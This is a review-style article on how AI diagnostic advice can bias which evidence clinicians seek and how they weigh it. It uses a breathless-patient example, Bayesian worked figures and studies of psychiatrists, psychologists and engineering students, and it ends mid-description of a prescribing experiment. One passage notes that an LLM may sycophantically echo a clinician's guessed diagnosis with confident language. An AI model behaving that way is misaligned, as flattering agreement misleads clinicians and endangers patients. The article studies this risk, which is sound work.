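# How AI recommendations can bias the evidence clinicians look for

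## What it means for AI advice to cause confirmation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a patient. Some systems read scans or estimate a risk, and newer ones use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, to answer questions. A clinician who receives a suggested diagnosis still has to choose what to ask, examine and test, and the suggestion may influence those choices as well as the final answer. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or remember evidence that supports a belief already held or suggested. An AI recommendation can introduce such a belief or strengthen one the clinician already held.

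### One patient, four errors

A person arrives at an emergency department short of breath. The cause could be pneumonia (a lung infection) or a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the lung's arteries). Doctors usually treat pneumonia with antibiotics and a clot with blood thinners, and a missed clot can kill. Suppose the AI software puts pneumonia at the top of its list of diagnoses, but the patient has a clot.

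One clinician sees the AI's answer of pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics, skipping some of the questions and tests she would normally go through. She skips those about pneumonia as much as those about a clot. This is reduced search, in which a clinician looks for less evidence of every kind because advice is available.

Her colleague checks more things. He asks about fever and phlegm, listens for crackles, orders a chest X-ray and sends off a sputum sample, but he does not ask about recent surgery, look for a swollen calf or order the scan that would show a clot. This is selective search, which means looking mainly for evidence that would support the favoured diagnosis. He may well have gathered more evidence than he would have without the software, so he would look careful if judged by the number of tests he did.

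The clinician may instead read about the swollen calf in the nurse's notes but put it down to an old football injury. Her search was adequate, but she made the mistake of discounting, which means seeing evidence against the favoured diagnosis and giving it too little weight.

In the remaining case, the clinician wrongly suspects pneumonia before opening the software, and the recommendation agrees. This is called false confirmation, in which an AI error matches the clinician's own error and so strengthens it. The agreement removes the doubt that might have led the clinician to order a scan. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to a study by Rosenbacke of doctors who used AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections.

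It matters whether the clinician had a view before seeing the AI's advice. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of clinicians making treatment decisions with AI information, distinguishes "Confirmation", in which the AI matched a plan the clinician already had, from the less common "Acceptance", in which the clinician had no plan yet and took the AI's. One participant, on learning that most colleagues would also withhold fluids, described "a little reassurance". Such a reaction need not be biased, because agreement from a good source is evidence. Agreement does harm when the source is wrong or the clinician stops checking too soon.

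### The terms, and where they overlap

*Clarifying the muddle*, a 2026 attempt to sort the cognitive biases named in medical writing, counts more than one hundred. Several of these labels fit the case of the breathless patient, and different authors define them differently.

The standard account of confirmation bias comes from *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a review of the psychological literature. In this account, people search for evidence that they expect to support their hypothesis, interpret what they find in its favour, and remember the evidence as fitting better than it did. Nickerson describes "unwitting selectivity in the acquisition and use of evidence", whereas a prosecutor builds a one-sided case deliberately. He also stresses that people do this even with hypotheses in which they have no stake, so a clinician can start testing an AI's suggestion one-sidedly without caring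 whether the software is right.

Medical authors often use the term "confirmation bias" more narrowly. *Rethinking clinical decision-making to improve clinical reasoning* defines it as ignoring the evidence against an initial diagnosis, which covers how clinicians discount evidence but not how they search for it. Health Education England's guidance for the country's health service, *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, uses the term for something close to false confirmation, where clinicians accept AI output uncritically because it agrees with their intuition.

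Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a clinician gives antibiotics because the software wrongly listed pneumonia. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a clinician never considers a clot because software meant to flag clots did not. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines the bias as over-reliance and does not mention how people look for evidence.

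Other definitions of automation bias do mention how people search for information, and these can overlap with confirmation bias. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) quotes an older description by Skitka and colleagues, in which commission errors can come from "not seeking out confirmatory or disconfirmatory information", or from discounting other sources. Someone who seeks neither kind is showing reduced search. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the decision maker disregards, or does not search for, *contradictory* information once the AI's solution seems correct. That sounds much more like selective search and discounting. So two teams can both report "automation bias" and mean different behaviour, and one of them may mean what a psychologist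 would call confirmation bias.

Anchoring is staying too close to the first value or diagnosis encountered. In the original psychological work, the anchor could be an irrelevant number. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, give the example of telling a doctor "you are the 47th patient today". Such an anchor can pull an estimate towards it without giving anyone a hypothesis to test, whereas "pneumonia" points to particular questions and tests. Martínez and Martínez therefore place anchoring at the initial weighting of information and confirmation bias in the processing that follows. In practice, one can lead to the other, and clinical usage blurs the distinction. The US patient-safety agency AHRQ, for example, describes anchoring as failing to reconsider a provisional diagnosis in the face of conflicting information,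 which is hard to distinguish from discounting that information.

Premature closure means settling on a diagnosis before gathering or checking enough information. It should save time, whereas *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors* describes confirmation bias as taking time to collect selective support. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tried to use reading time to detect premature closure. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, without AI. Some cases had a striking but misleading detail near the start, and in those cases the students' mean accuracy score fell from 0.27 to 0.11 and their reading time from 0.49 to 0.44 seconds per word. The researchers take this as a sign of premature closure, but they concede that students who read on only to verify a first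 hunch might also have read faster. They had also told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct.

### What makes advice seem authoritative

People have to believe a suggestion at least a little before it can steer their search for evidence. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) studied lay people using a symptom checker. Their paper, *What's the Difference?*, draws on Nickerson for four conditions that strengthen confirmation bias: a firm prior commitment, ambiguous evidence, a credible source and a personal wish for one conclusion. Hospitals and software makers have a good deal of influence over the source's credibility.

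Much of that credibility comes from a record of being right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in which the researchers built up the AI's reputation with correct cases before introducing errors. Manzey and colleagues review experiments in which people who had never seen an automated aid fail in training were more likely to accept its diagnoses without checking them. Health Education England expects the same in routine use, particularly where failures are rare or go unreported. Clinicians have good reason to rely on a system that is usually right, but its overall record doesn't help them notice when it is wrong about a particular patient.

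Official approval works similarly. Health Education England notes that the validation requirements of the NHS breast screening programme can justify high confidence in a tightly controlled setting. That confidence becomes false reassurance if a clinician extends it to patients or uses that the validation did not cover.

How the advice is presented also matters. A stated confidence of 92% looks like a measurement, and a fluent explanation gives the clinician a story that fits the fever but not the calf. Sánchez considers it plausible, but not yet directly tested, that an LLM's assured language conveys more confidence than it should. Experiments have, however, varied explanations and confidence displays in other kinds of system. A clinician who types "probably pneumonia" into a chatbot along with the symptoms may also steer the model towards pneumonia. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in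 Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* warns that the model's confident reply could then appear to validate the clinician's own guess.

### Weight of advice

Suppose a clinician puts the chance of pneumonia at 40%, sees that the software puts it at 80%, and settles on 60%. Researchers often describe such a shift by its weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves after seeing it:

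weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

In this example, the value is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. A value of 0 means the clinician did not change her estimate, 1 means she adopted the advice in full, and a negative value means she moved away from it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically move about 0.3 of the way from their first estimate toward the advice, and that general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 0.54. The paper calls the second figure a moderate anchoring effect, but the number alone does not establish that. The paper also says that moving halfway is generally the rational response to well-intentioned advice that is independent of one's first estimate, and if the AI is the better judge, moving further would be better. A high weight of advice becomes worrying when the advice is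 wrong and the clinician could have found that out.

The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the clinician's first estimate, because the denominator is zero. Yet a perfect match between two wrong estimates is the clearest case of false confirmation. The formula doesn't measure how much evidence the clinician looked for, either. If one clinician goes from 40 to 60 after ordering three tests and another does so without looking at anything, both score 0.5.

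### What would count as direct evidence

The four clinicians in the emergency department all diagnosed pneumonia, but each made a different error. A researcher who records only the final diagnosis can't tell these errors apart. A fifth clinician might have examined all the evidence fairly and still made the wrong diagnosis because they lacked knowledge. And if the patient does have pneumonia, a clinician who looked only for signs of pneumonia would be scored as correct.

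Rosbach and colleagues count "negative consultations", in which a person makes a correct estimate without the AI and then changes it because of wrong advice. This is a better measure than counting wrong answers because it ties the error to the advice. But it does not show whether the person looked at less evidence, looked at it one-sidedly, or saw the contrary evidence and dismissed it.

It is also not enough to show that people change their diagnosis more often when an AI disagrees with them than when it agrees. In the symptom-checker study, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that 81 lay participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of trials when the AI contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. They treat this gap as part of a confirmation bias towards the AI. But an unbiased person would also show a gap of this kind, since nobody has a reason to switch when the AI agrees with them.

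A study can show selective search only if participants can choose which evidence to look for. Much of the research uses vignettes, or written patient cases. Martínez and Martínez note that these can present the whole case at once, present it in stages, or let participants request the history, findings and tests they want. Only the last, interactive form offers a real choice of evidence. Researchers also need to record what the clinician suspected before the advice appeared, and which items the clinician requested, in what order. They need to decide in advance which items would count for the suggested diagnosis and which against it, and to compare clinicians who saw the advice with similar clinicians who did not, preferably by random assignment. Selective search would appear as a shift in the balance between the two kinds of item, for example if advice of "pneumonia" made clinicians request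 a smaller share of the items that could reveal a clot. A fall in requests of both kinds together would instead be reduced search.

Asking participants for a first diagnosis may itself strengthen the bias, because it commits them to an answer. Martínez and Martínez suggest varying whether participants form their hypotheses before or after the cue, so that researchers can see the effect of asking.

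Manzey and colleagues logged which readings people checked before accepting a diagnostic aid's advice, though they studied engineering students rather than clinicians. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system whose readings stayed hidden until clicked. Two to four specific readings were enough to verify most of the aid's diagnoses, so the researchers could tell from the log who had checked properly. In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not verified it fully, and only a minority of those who had checked everything made the error. These results are good evidence that people searched less but weaker evidence that they searched selectively, because the readings that would support a correct diagnosis were largely the same ones that would expose a wrong one. Manzey and colleagues also concluded that some people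 open the contradictory reading without taking it in, a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect that a record of clicks or eye movements cannot rule out.

Even a complete log doesn't show why a clinician made each request. In a classic experiment that Nickerson discusses, people try to discover a rule about number triplets by proposing triplets of their own. The psychologist Wetherick objected in 1962 that someone who proposes 3-5-7 might be hoping to support "numbers rising by two" or trying to eliminate "rising even numbers". Similarly, a clinician may order a chest X-ray to support the software's diagnosis of pneumonia, or because clear lungs would cast doubt on it. A single order is therefore little evidence of selective search, which has to be shown by a pattern across many requests and many clinicians. Researchers can also ask clinicians to think aloud, but this may change how they approach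 the task, as Nagendran and colleagues note.

Some studies outside AI have recorded search in this way. In one by Mendel and colleagues, which Rosbach and colleagues (2024) summarise, 13% of psychiatrists searched for evidence to confirm their first diagnosis, and they were more likely than the others to end up with a wrong diagnosis.

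## How a first diagnosis steers the search for evidence

A doctor who suspects pneumonia will probably ask first about fever and phlegm, because patients with pneumonia tend to have them. Psychologists call this habit of testing an idea by looking for what should be there if it is true the positive test strategy. Klayman and Ha (1987) proposed the term in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* and argued that the strategy explains much of what their colleagues had called confirmation bias.

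A clinician who asks about a symptom that her first diagnosis predicts can still find evidence against it, as when she asks about fever and the patient has had none. Whether this habit does harm depends on which questions she picks and how she interprets the answers.

### When looking for supporting signs works

Klayman and Ha began with a puzzle devised by the psychologist Wason, in which participants had to work out a hidden rule for number triplets. Wason told them that 2-4-6 fitted the rule. Many guessed "numbers rising by two", tried triplets such as 8-10-12, were told "yes" each time and became confident in their guess. The actual rule was any rising numbers. Every triplet that fitted their guess also fitted the rule, so these positive tests could never expose the mistake. Trying 2-4-7 would have exposed it, because that triplet fits the rule but not the guess.

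Wason thought people were seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha pointed out that he had chosen a rule broader than the obvious guess. If the rule had been narrower, such as "consecutive even numbers", people who tested 1-3-5 because it fit their guess would have been told "no" and learned that the guess was wrong. They would have learned nothing from testing triplets that didn't fit it.

Klayman and Ha argued that outside such puzzles, positive tests are often the better choice, because people mostly form theories about uncommon things. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an illness affects 100 people in every 1,000, and a rule of thumb flags 100 people, 70 of them correctly. The rule wrongly flags 30 of those 100 people (30%) and misses 30 sick people among the 900 it did not flag (about 3%), so checking a flagged person is nine times as likely to reveal a mistake. In general the ratio is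 (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of people with the illness, as long as the rule flags about as many people as are ill. They add that a tester may still have good reason to check the other group. With a dangerous infectious disease, a missed case matters more than a false alarm, so it can be worth searching among the people who seemed healthy.

For a doctor with one patient, Klayman and Ha's discussion of personality tests is more useful. In experiments by Snyder and Swann, participants testing whether a person was an extrovert often chose to ask what the person would do to liven up a party. The reply reveals little, because introverts can answer that question just as readily as extroverts. Klayman and Ha blame the choice of an uninformative question and think positive testing itself was harmless. Asking a patient with suspected pneumonia whether breathing is difficult has the same flaw,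 since a patient with a clot in the lung would also say yes.

A diagnosis can also be too narrow, like the guess in Wason's experiment. If a patient has both pneumonia and a clot, every test for pneumonia will come back positive, and only a test for something else would reveal the clot.

### Working through the breathless patient

In this example, which uses invented figures, a patient has either pneumonia or a clot, but not both. Before the doctor sees the software's answer, she thinks the two are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The software names the right illness 80% of the time, whichever one the patient has. It is therefore four times as likely to answer "pneumonia" for a patient with pneumonia (80%) as for one with a clot (20%). If it answers "pneumonia", the odds of pneumonia become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. If she treats for pneumonia now, she will be wrong about one such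 patient in five.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, handles each further finding in the same way:

new odds = old odds × (share of pneumonia patients with the finding / share of clot patients with it)

Suppose 60% of pneumonia patients and 50% of clot patients have a fever. A fever multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises them from 4 to 4.8 and the chance of pneumonia from 80% to 83%. Without a fever, the odds fall to 3.2 and the chance to 76%. She would treat for pneumonia either way, so asking about fever doesn't change how often she is wrong.

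Now suppose she orders a scan that shows a clot in 90% of patients who have one, and also, mistakenly, in 5% of patients with pneumonia. Out of 1,000 patients for whom the software said "pneumonia", the results would look like this:

| | Patient has pneumonia | Patient has a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Scan shows a clot | 40 | 180 |
| Scan shows no clot | 760 | 20 |

If she follows the scan, she wrongly diagnoses a clot in 40 patients and misses a clot in another 20. That makes 60 errors in 1,000 patients, or 6%, compared with 20% before. Missed clots fall from 200 to 20.

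The scan is better than the fever question because its results differ more between pneumonia and clot patients, not simply because it looks for the rival illness. Suppose a chest X-ray showed signs of pneumonia in 90% of pneumonia patients and 5% of clot patients. Ordering it would be a positive test of the software's suggestion, but it would still cut the doctor's errors from 20% to 9%. A doctor who considers only how often pneumonia causes fever, and not how often a clot does, can't tell whether asking about fever is useful.

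### Asking lopsided questions and misreading the answers

The doctor who asked about fever and moved from 80% to 83% wasted a question, but she ended up with the right probability. McKenzie argues in *Hypothesis Testing and Evaluation* that positive testing in general is inefficient, but that it produces overconfidence only if people fail to allow for their one-sided choice of questions when they weigh the answers.

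People often fail to allow for how they asked when they weigh the answers. Drawing on an earlier review by Klayman, McKenzie describes several cases in which a harmless way of asking combines with a harmless-looking way of weighing to produce a bias. For example, people tend to answer "yes" to questions in social settings, and interviewers apparently don't correct for that. If a doctor asks mostly about symptoms of pneumonia, an obliging patient will say yes to some of them. People also react more strongly to a feature that is present than to one that is absent, so a doctor asking about signs of pneumonia will give more weight to a fever she finds than to the absence of phlegm.

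McKenzie recounts an experiment by Slowiaczek and colleagues that measured a related mistake. Participants had to work out whether an imaginary creature was a "Glom" or a "Fizo", starting from even odds. About 10% of Gloms and 50% of Fizos had a certain feature. If the creature lacked the feature, confidence that it was a Glom should have risen from 50% to 64%, and participants came close at 62%. If it had the feature, confidence should have dropped to 17%, but it dropped only to 27%. Even though they had no stake in the answer, participants handled the weak supporting evidence about right and underreacted to the strong contrary evidence.

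McKenzie is hesitant to call every such reaction an error. It can be reasonable to doubt a surprising result, since a finding that contradicts a well-supported belief is more likely than most to be a mistake. A doctor who is 80% sure of pneumonia has some reason to wonder whether the scan was a false alarm. But the calculation above already includes that doubt and still gives 180 real clots to 40 false alarms.

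### Counting the same fever twice

Raising the probability from 80% to 83% was correct only if the software hadn't already taken the fever into account. Software that reads the patient's record will often have the temperature. If it used the fever to estimate this patient's chance of pneumonia at 80%, the estimate should stay at 80% after the doctor looks at the thermometer. Raising it to 83% would count the fever twice.

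An error of three percentage points is small, but it grows with every finding she checks. Suppose the patient also has phlegm and crackles in the lungs, each twice as common with pneumonia as with a clot, and the software used those as well. A doctor who treats all three findings as fresh evidence will multiply 4 by 1.2, by 2 and by 2 again, and get odds of about 19 to 1 for pneumonia. She now puts the chance of a clot at 5% when it is really 20%, and may well decide against a scan. She will also feel she has been thorough because three separate findings fit the computer's answer, though they were bound to fit it fairly well, since the computer had used them to reach it.

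A clinician's initial view can contain the same mistake as the software's answer. If both are based on the same record, she should not treat the software's answer as independent evidence.

A fact that the software lacked deserves more attention. If the patient mentions a knee operation three weeks ago that never reached the record, that information is new and should change the odds. A doctor who has just read the software's advice will therefore usually learn more by asking about things the software could not have had data on than by going back over the data it had. To do that, she has to know what went into the recommendation.

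### When it makes sense to stop looking

A test is worth doing only if some possible result would change what the doctor does, but people don't always see this. Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave participants a patient with an 80% chance of an invented disease, "globoma". The only other possibilities were two diseases with different treatments. A scan would be positive for one of these and negative for the other, but globoma patients were equally likely to get either result. Whatever the scan showed, globoma would still be at least twice as likely as the alternative, so the doctor should treat for globoma. Many participants wanted the scan anyway, even if it was expensive.

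Accurate advice can also make an otherwise useful test pointless. Suppose the software in the pneumonia example was right 96% of the time. Of 1,000 patients it labels as having pneumonia, 960 do and 40 have a clot. The scan would detect 36 of the clots but wrongly indicate a clot in 48 of the pneumonia patients, so pneumonia would remain the more likely diagnosis even after a positive scan. A doctor who only wanted to be right as often as possible could skip the scan. This scan stops being useful for this purpose once the software is right just under 95% of the time.

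But doctors don't consider all errors equally bad. If missing a clot is ten times as bad as treating one that isn't there, the doctor should treat for a clot whenever its chance is above 1 in 11. After a positive scan, the chance is 36 in 84, or 43%, so she should treat, and the scan is worth doing. She should skip it only if a clot would be much less likely even after a positive scan, or if the scan were fairly harmful.

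It can therefore be sensible for clinicians to search less when the software is accurate. A researcher who sees them order fewer tests after AI advice can't call it bias without working out how useful those tests would have been. The 96% also has to hold for patients like this one, and it may not if, for example, she has a new scar on her knee.

### Psychiatrists choosing what to read

In *Confirmation bias: why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011) tested whether clinicians search selectively for evidence once they have a diagnosis in mind. They recruited 75 psychiatrists with an average of six years' experience, from three hospitals, and 75 medical students. In a session of about half an hour with an experimenter, each participant read about Mr L, a 65-year-old retired accountant who had come to hospital after a suspected overdose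 of sleeping pills. Mr L described himself as fun-loving by nature, but for some time he had often been sad and close to tears.

Participants had to choose between a severe depressive episode and Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's was correct, but the researchers had written the case to mislead them, and 97% of the psychiatrists and 95% of the students first chose depression. Participants then saw twelve short summaries of further information, six pointing to each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text of as many as they wanted, one at a time. The summaries made an equally strong case for both illnesses, but the full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression. After reading what they had requested, participants gave a final diagnosis and recommended treatment.

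Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if the person requested more items for their first diagnosis than against it, disconfirmatory if they requested more against it, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

| Type of search | Psychiatrists | Wrong final diagnosis | Students | Wrong final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory | 10 (13%) | 70% | 19 (25%) | 63% |
| Balanced | 32 (43%) | 47% | 33 (44%) | 27% |
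| Disconfirmatory | 33 (44%) | 27% | 23 (31%) | 26% |

On average, the psychiatrists read 4.6 items that challenged their first diagnosis and 3.8 that supported it, while the students read roughly equal numbers of each. Less experienced psychiatrists more often favored supporting evidence in their search than more experienced ones did. The difference between psychiatrists and students could have been due to chance.

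The 70% error rate comes from only ten people, seven of whom were wrong. The pooled results for psychiatrists and students are more reliable. After adjusting for age, gender, experience and the number of items read, Mendel and colleagues found that the odds of a correct diagnosis were about seven times as high after a disconfirmatory search as after a confirmatory one (plausible range 2.5 to 21), and about three times as high after a balanced search. People who requested six items or fewer also had well under half the odds of a correct diagnosis of those who requested more.

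Selective search explains only a minority of the psychiatrists' mistakes. Of their 31 wrong diagnoses, 7 came from confirmatory searchers and 24 from people who had searched evenly or against their own view. If the ten confirmatory searchers had been wrong only as often as the balanced ones, the psychiatrists would have made two or three fewer errors. Many of those 24 must have read strong evidence for Alzheimer's and kept their diagnosis of depression, which looks more like discounting than selective search, although some may have read too few items to come across that evidence.

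The experiment also doesn't establish that confirmatory search caused the errors it accompanied. Participants chose how to search, and a psychiatrist already convinced of depression might have been both keener to read about it and harder to persuade. In addition, participants who read more of the texts contradicting their first diagnosis were likely to do better, because that diagnosis was nearly always wrong and those texts held the strong evidence. Mendel and colleagues accept that looking for contrary evidence could mislead people whose first diagnosis is right, so they recommend a balanced search.

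The errors affected treatment. Of the psychiatrists who diagnosed Alzheimer's, 93% recommended a dementia drug, compared with none of those who diagnosed depression.

### Questions clinicians think up for themselves

Mendel's participants chose from a list that showed which diagnosis each item favoured, but in a consultation clinicians have to think of the questions themselves. In *On the use of positive test strategies when diagnosing mental disorders*, van der Heijden, Cefo and colleagues (2022) asked 86 psychologists and psychiatrists, many still in training, to read a case, write down the diagnoses they thought most likely, and then list up to ten questions they would ask next. On average, participants wrote 5.7 questions that the researchers classed as confirming and 2.1 as disconfirming.

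For a second case, participants picked up to 15 questions from a list of 100. The share of disconfirming questions rose from 23% to 40%. The share of confirming ones barely changed, so the extra disconfirming questions seem to have replaced neutral ones. Supervisors, who had about 18 years' experience compared with the juniors' three, chose more disconfirming questions from the list than the juniors did but didn't write more of them unaided. That suggests experienced clinicians recognise a good challenge to their diagnosis more readily than they come up with one. However, the comparison between writing and choosing is weak because everyone wrote questions for one patient and chose them for another, and the mix of questions on the list would have affected what people picked.

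The surplus of confirming questions that Van der Heijden and colleagues found is weaker evidence of confirmation bias than they suggest. For a patient with suspected narcissistic personality disorder, they class "Do you long for admiration?" as confirming. But the patient can say no, and if people with the disorder nearly always long for admiration, a believable "no" would count strongly against the diagnosis. The researchers counted confirming questions but didn't measure how informative they were, and they acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether people who asked more of them ended up with worse diagnoses.

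*Confirmatory Information Seeking Is Robust in Psychologists' Diagnostic Reasoning* (Neal, MacLean and colleagues, 2024) found a much stronger preference for confirming information when people were forced to choose. The researchers recruited 149 licensed American psychologists with an interest in legal work. Each read about a Mr G, whose symptoms could fit either antisocial personality disorder or alcohol use disorder, and ranked four possible diagnoses. The researchers then offered two pieces of information and asked which one the psychologist would want first to test the top-ranked diagnosis. Of those who answered, 92% chose the confirming option. In a second study, 131 other psychologists made three such choices in a row, and 90% chose the confirming option the first time, 84% the second and 77% the third.

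The 92% figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because a psychologist who simply started with the official criteria would have scored as biased. For psychologists who suspected antisocial personality disorder, the "confirming" option was to ask whether Mr G had shown a lasting pattern of violating other people's rights since the age of 15. That is a criterion for the disorder in the standard diagnostic manual, so a "no" would count strongly against the diagnosis. The "disconfirming" option was to ask whether a substance use disorder could explain his symptoms. Neal and colleagues consider this question more informative because a single answer could show that the psychologist suspected the wrong disorder, but they also note that a person can have both disorders, in which case a "yes" wouldn't rule out antisocial personality disorder.

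Neal and colleagues gave participants a three-question test of whether they stop to check an answer that comes quickly to mind. Each additional correct answer cut the odds of choosing the confirming option by almost half. This suggests that good practice doesn't fully explain why participants chose that option. If asking the confirming question were clearly the best choice, the more reflective psychologists should have chosen it at least as often as the others.

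Differences between the tasks explain much of the gap between Mendel's psychiatrists, 13% of whom searched in a confirmatory way, and Neal's psychologists, 92% of whom did. Neal's participants could ask for only one piece of information at a time, and their preference for confirmatory evidence weakened as they got more choices. Mendel's could read all twelve items, and on average they read about eight. Clinicians may usually begin by looking for evidence that would support their diagnosis and check the alternatives later. If so, anything that ends the search early, including advice that makes the answer seem settled, would leave them with mostly supporting evidence, even if they weren't trying to avoid the rest. None of the three experiments tested this directly.

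### A diagnosis that came from someone else

Clinicians often hear a diagnosis before they have formed their own. In an emergency department, for example, a short triage note states the reason for a patient's visit. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, studied patients with known heart failure who came in short of breath. When the triage note mentioned heart failure, doctors were less likely to test for a pulmonary embolism, or slower to do so. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that testing was one third lower for these patients, but that they had the same rate of embolism over the following 30 days as patients whose notes didn't mention heart failure. The study covered 108,019 patients, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal.

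If clots were equally common in both groups, the doctors had no good reason to look for them less often in one. But the wording of the notes wasn't randomly assigned. A nurse may write "heart failure" because the patient's ankles are swollen, and the doctor, who also sees the ankles, may be responding to them rather than to the note. The equal rates of embolism make this explanation less convincing, though they include only the clots that somebody eventually found. Ly and Song (2023) agreed in *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, a reply to critics, that controlled experiments would be useful.

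Ly and colleagues call the effect anchoring. A note that names an illness could also cause confirmation bias, under the distinction drawn by Martínez and Martínez. They make the same argument about an experiment by Sánchez Ordóñez and colleagues, in which a diagnosis suggested by the patient influenced doctors' conclusions. They also consider it an open question whether preliminary diagnoses displayed in electronic records act as simple anchors or lead to a one-sided search.

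Only one of the studies without AI compares a supplied diagnosis with a person's own. In *Decision-making bias in psychotherapy*, 72 doctoral students in psychology watched a video of a therapist with a client. Some developed their own hypothesis about the client, while others received either a plausible or a less plausible one from the researchers. Students who developed their own hypothesis or received the plausible one were more likely to test it in a confirmatory way than those who received the less plausible one. Holding the students accountable for their answers made no difference. So a hypothesis supplied by someone else may also steer the search, as long as it seems believable. Lay people behave similarly. In *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information*, participants read that a drug might be causing a syndrome. Depending on their group, they then preferred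 to check the records of patients who had taken the drug or of patients who had developed the syndrome.

Whether a computer's suggestion would work like this depends partly on why people search one-sidedly. Mendel and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is cognitive dissonance. People who have committed to a decision find evidence against it unpleasant, so they avoid it. A doctor has not committed herself to a computer's diagnosis, and might even enjoy proving it wrong. The second explanation is effort, since sticking with a diagnosis is easier than trying to disprove it. That would apply to a computer's diagnosis as much as to her own, and perhaps more, because the computer has also saved her the work of thinking of it.

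The result with the doctoral students fits the second explanation better. Certainty may matter more than either explanation. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, the doctors who felt surest at the start asked for the least information, whether or not they had received suggestions. But the students got their hypothesis from the researchers running the experiment, and Mendel's psychiatrists had only their own diagnoses to defend. A clinician might trust software either more or less than those sources, and would usually know less about how it reached its answer.

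## Experiments that record what clinicians look up after computer advice

Few medical studies have logged what clinicians check after seeing a computer's diagnosis. The method comes from control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues, in which engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system with diagnostic software.

### Readings opened before accepting a diagnosis

In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 23 students had to click to see each reading, such as the flow of nitrogen, so the researchers could compare the readings they opened with the ones they needed to verify the software's diagnosis. The students opened 60% of the relevant readings on average. When the software eventually gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of them followed it. While the software was still right, those students had opened 49% of the relevant readings,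 compared with 89% among the students who later caught the mistake. However, about one in five of those who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed to reject it.

During training, about half the students had seen the software fail to raise an alarm. These students later opened more readings between alarms than the others (about 19 a minute against 14), but they did not check the software's diagnoses more thoroughly. They distrusted only the function that had failed. If clinicians react the same way, a doctor who knows that a system sometimes misses clots might still accept its diagnosis of pneumonia.

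Manzey and colleagues followed this with two larger experiments. In one, 42 students had the software's help and 14 worked without it. The software diagnosed eighteen faults correctly, then misdiagnosed the next. Of the 42 students with the software, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without it diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The log contained little evidence of carelessness. While the software was right, students opened 93.5% of the essential readings, and over time they saved effort mainly by skipping readings that were useful but not essential. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to reject it. Students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings clashed with the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long on each reading as before.

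In the other experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had first reported this experiment, and they identified three routes to a commission error. Of the 88 students, 11 made the error:

| Route to the error | Students |
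|---|---|
| Incomplete cross-checking: did not open all the readings they needed | 6 |
| Looking without taking it in: opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Discounting: could report the contradictory readings but accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

The student who discounted the evidence couldn't give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

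Eleven people are too few to tell how common each route is. Looking at a reading without taking it in is also hard to distinguish from confirmation bias. After their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues thought it unlikely that students had interpreted the readings in the software's favour, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. But in the second experiment, three of the four people who had looked without taking the reading in remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the software's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. They may have absorbed nothing and later filled the gap with what they expected, or they may have misread the number at the time. Either way, the mistake is what one would expect from confirmation bias.

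Seeing a wrong diagnosis made students more careful about diagnoses. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the software misdiagnose a fault followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it make one earlier mistake.

### Medical students and drug alerts

A complete check is harder to define in medicine, because a clinician could always ask another question. Prescribing is an exception, since a doctor can look up each drug in a standard reference. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated prescribing system and nine invented patients to 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each patient's list contained three or eight drugs, one of which was unsafe for that patient. The students had to prescribe every drug except the unsafe one.

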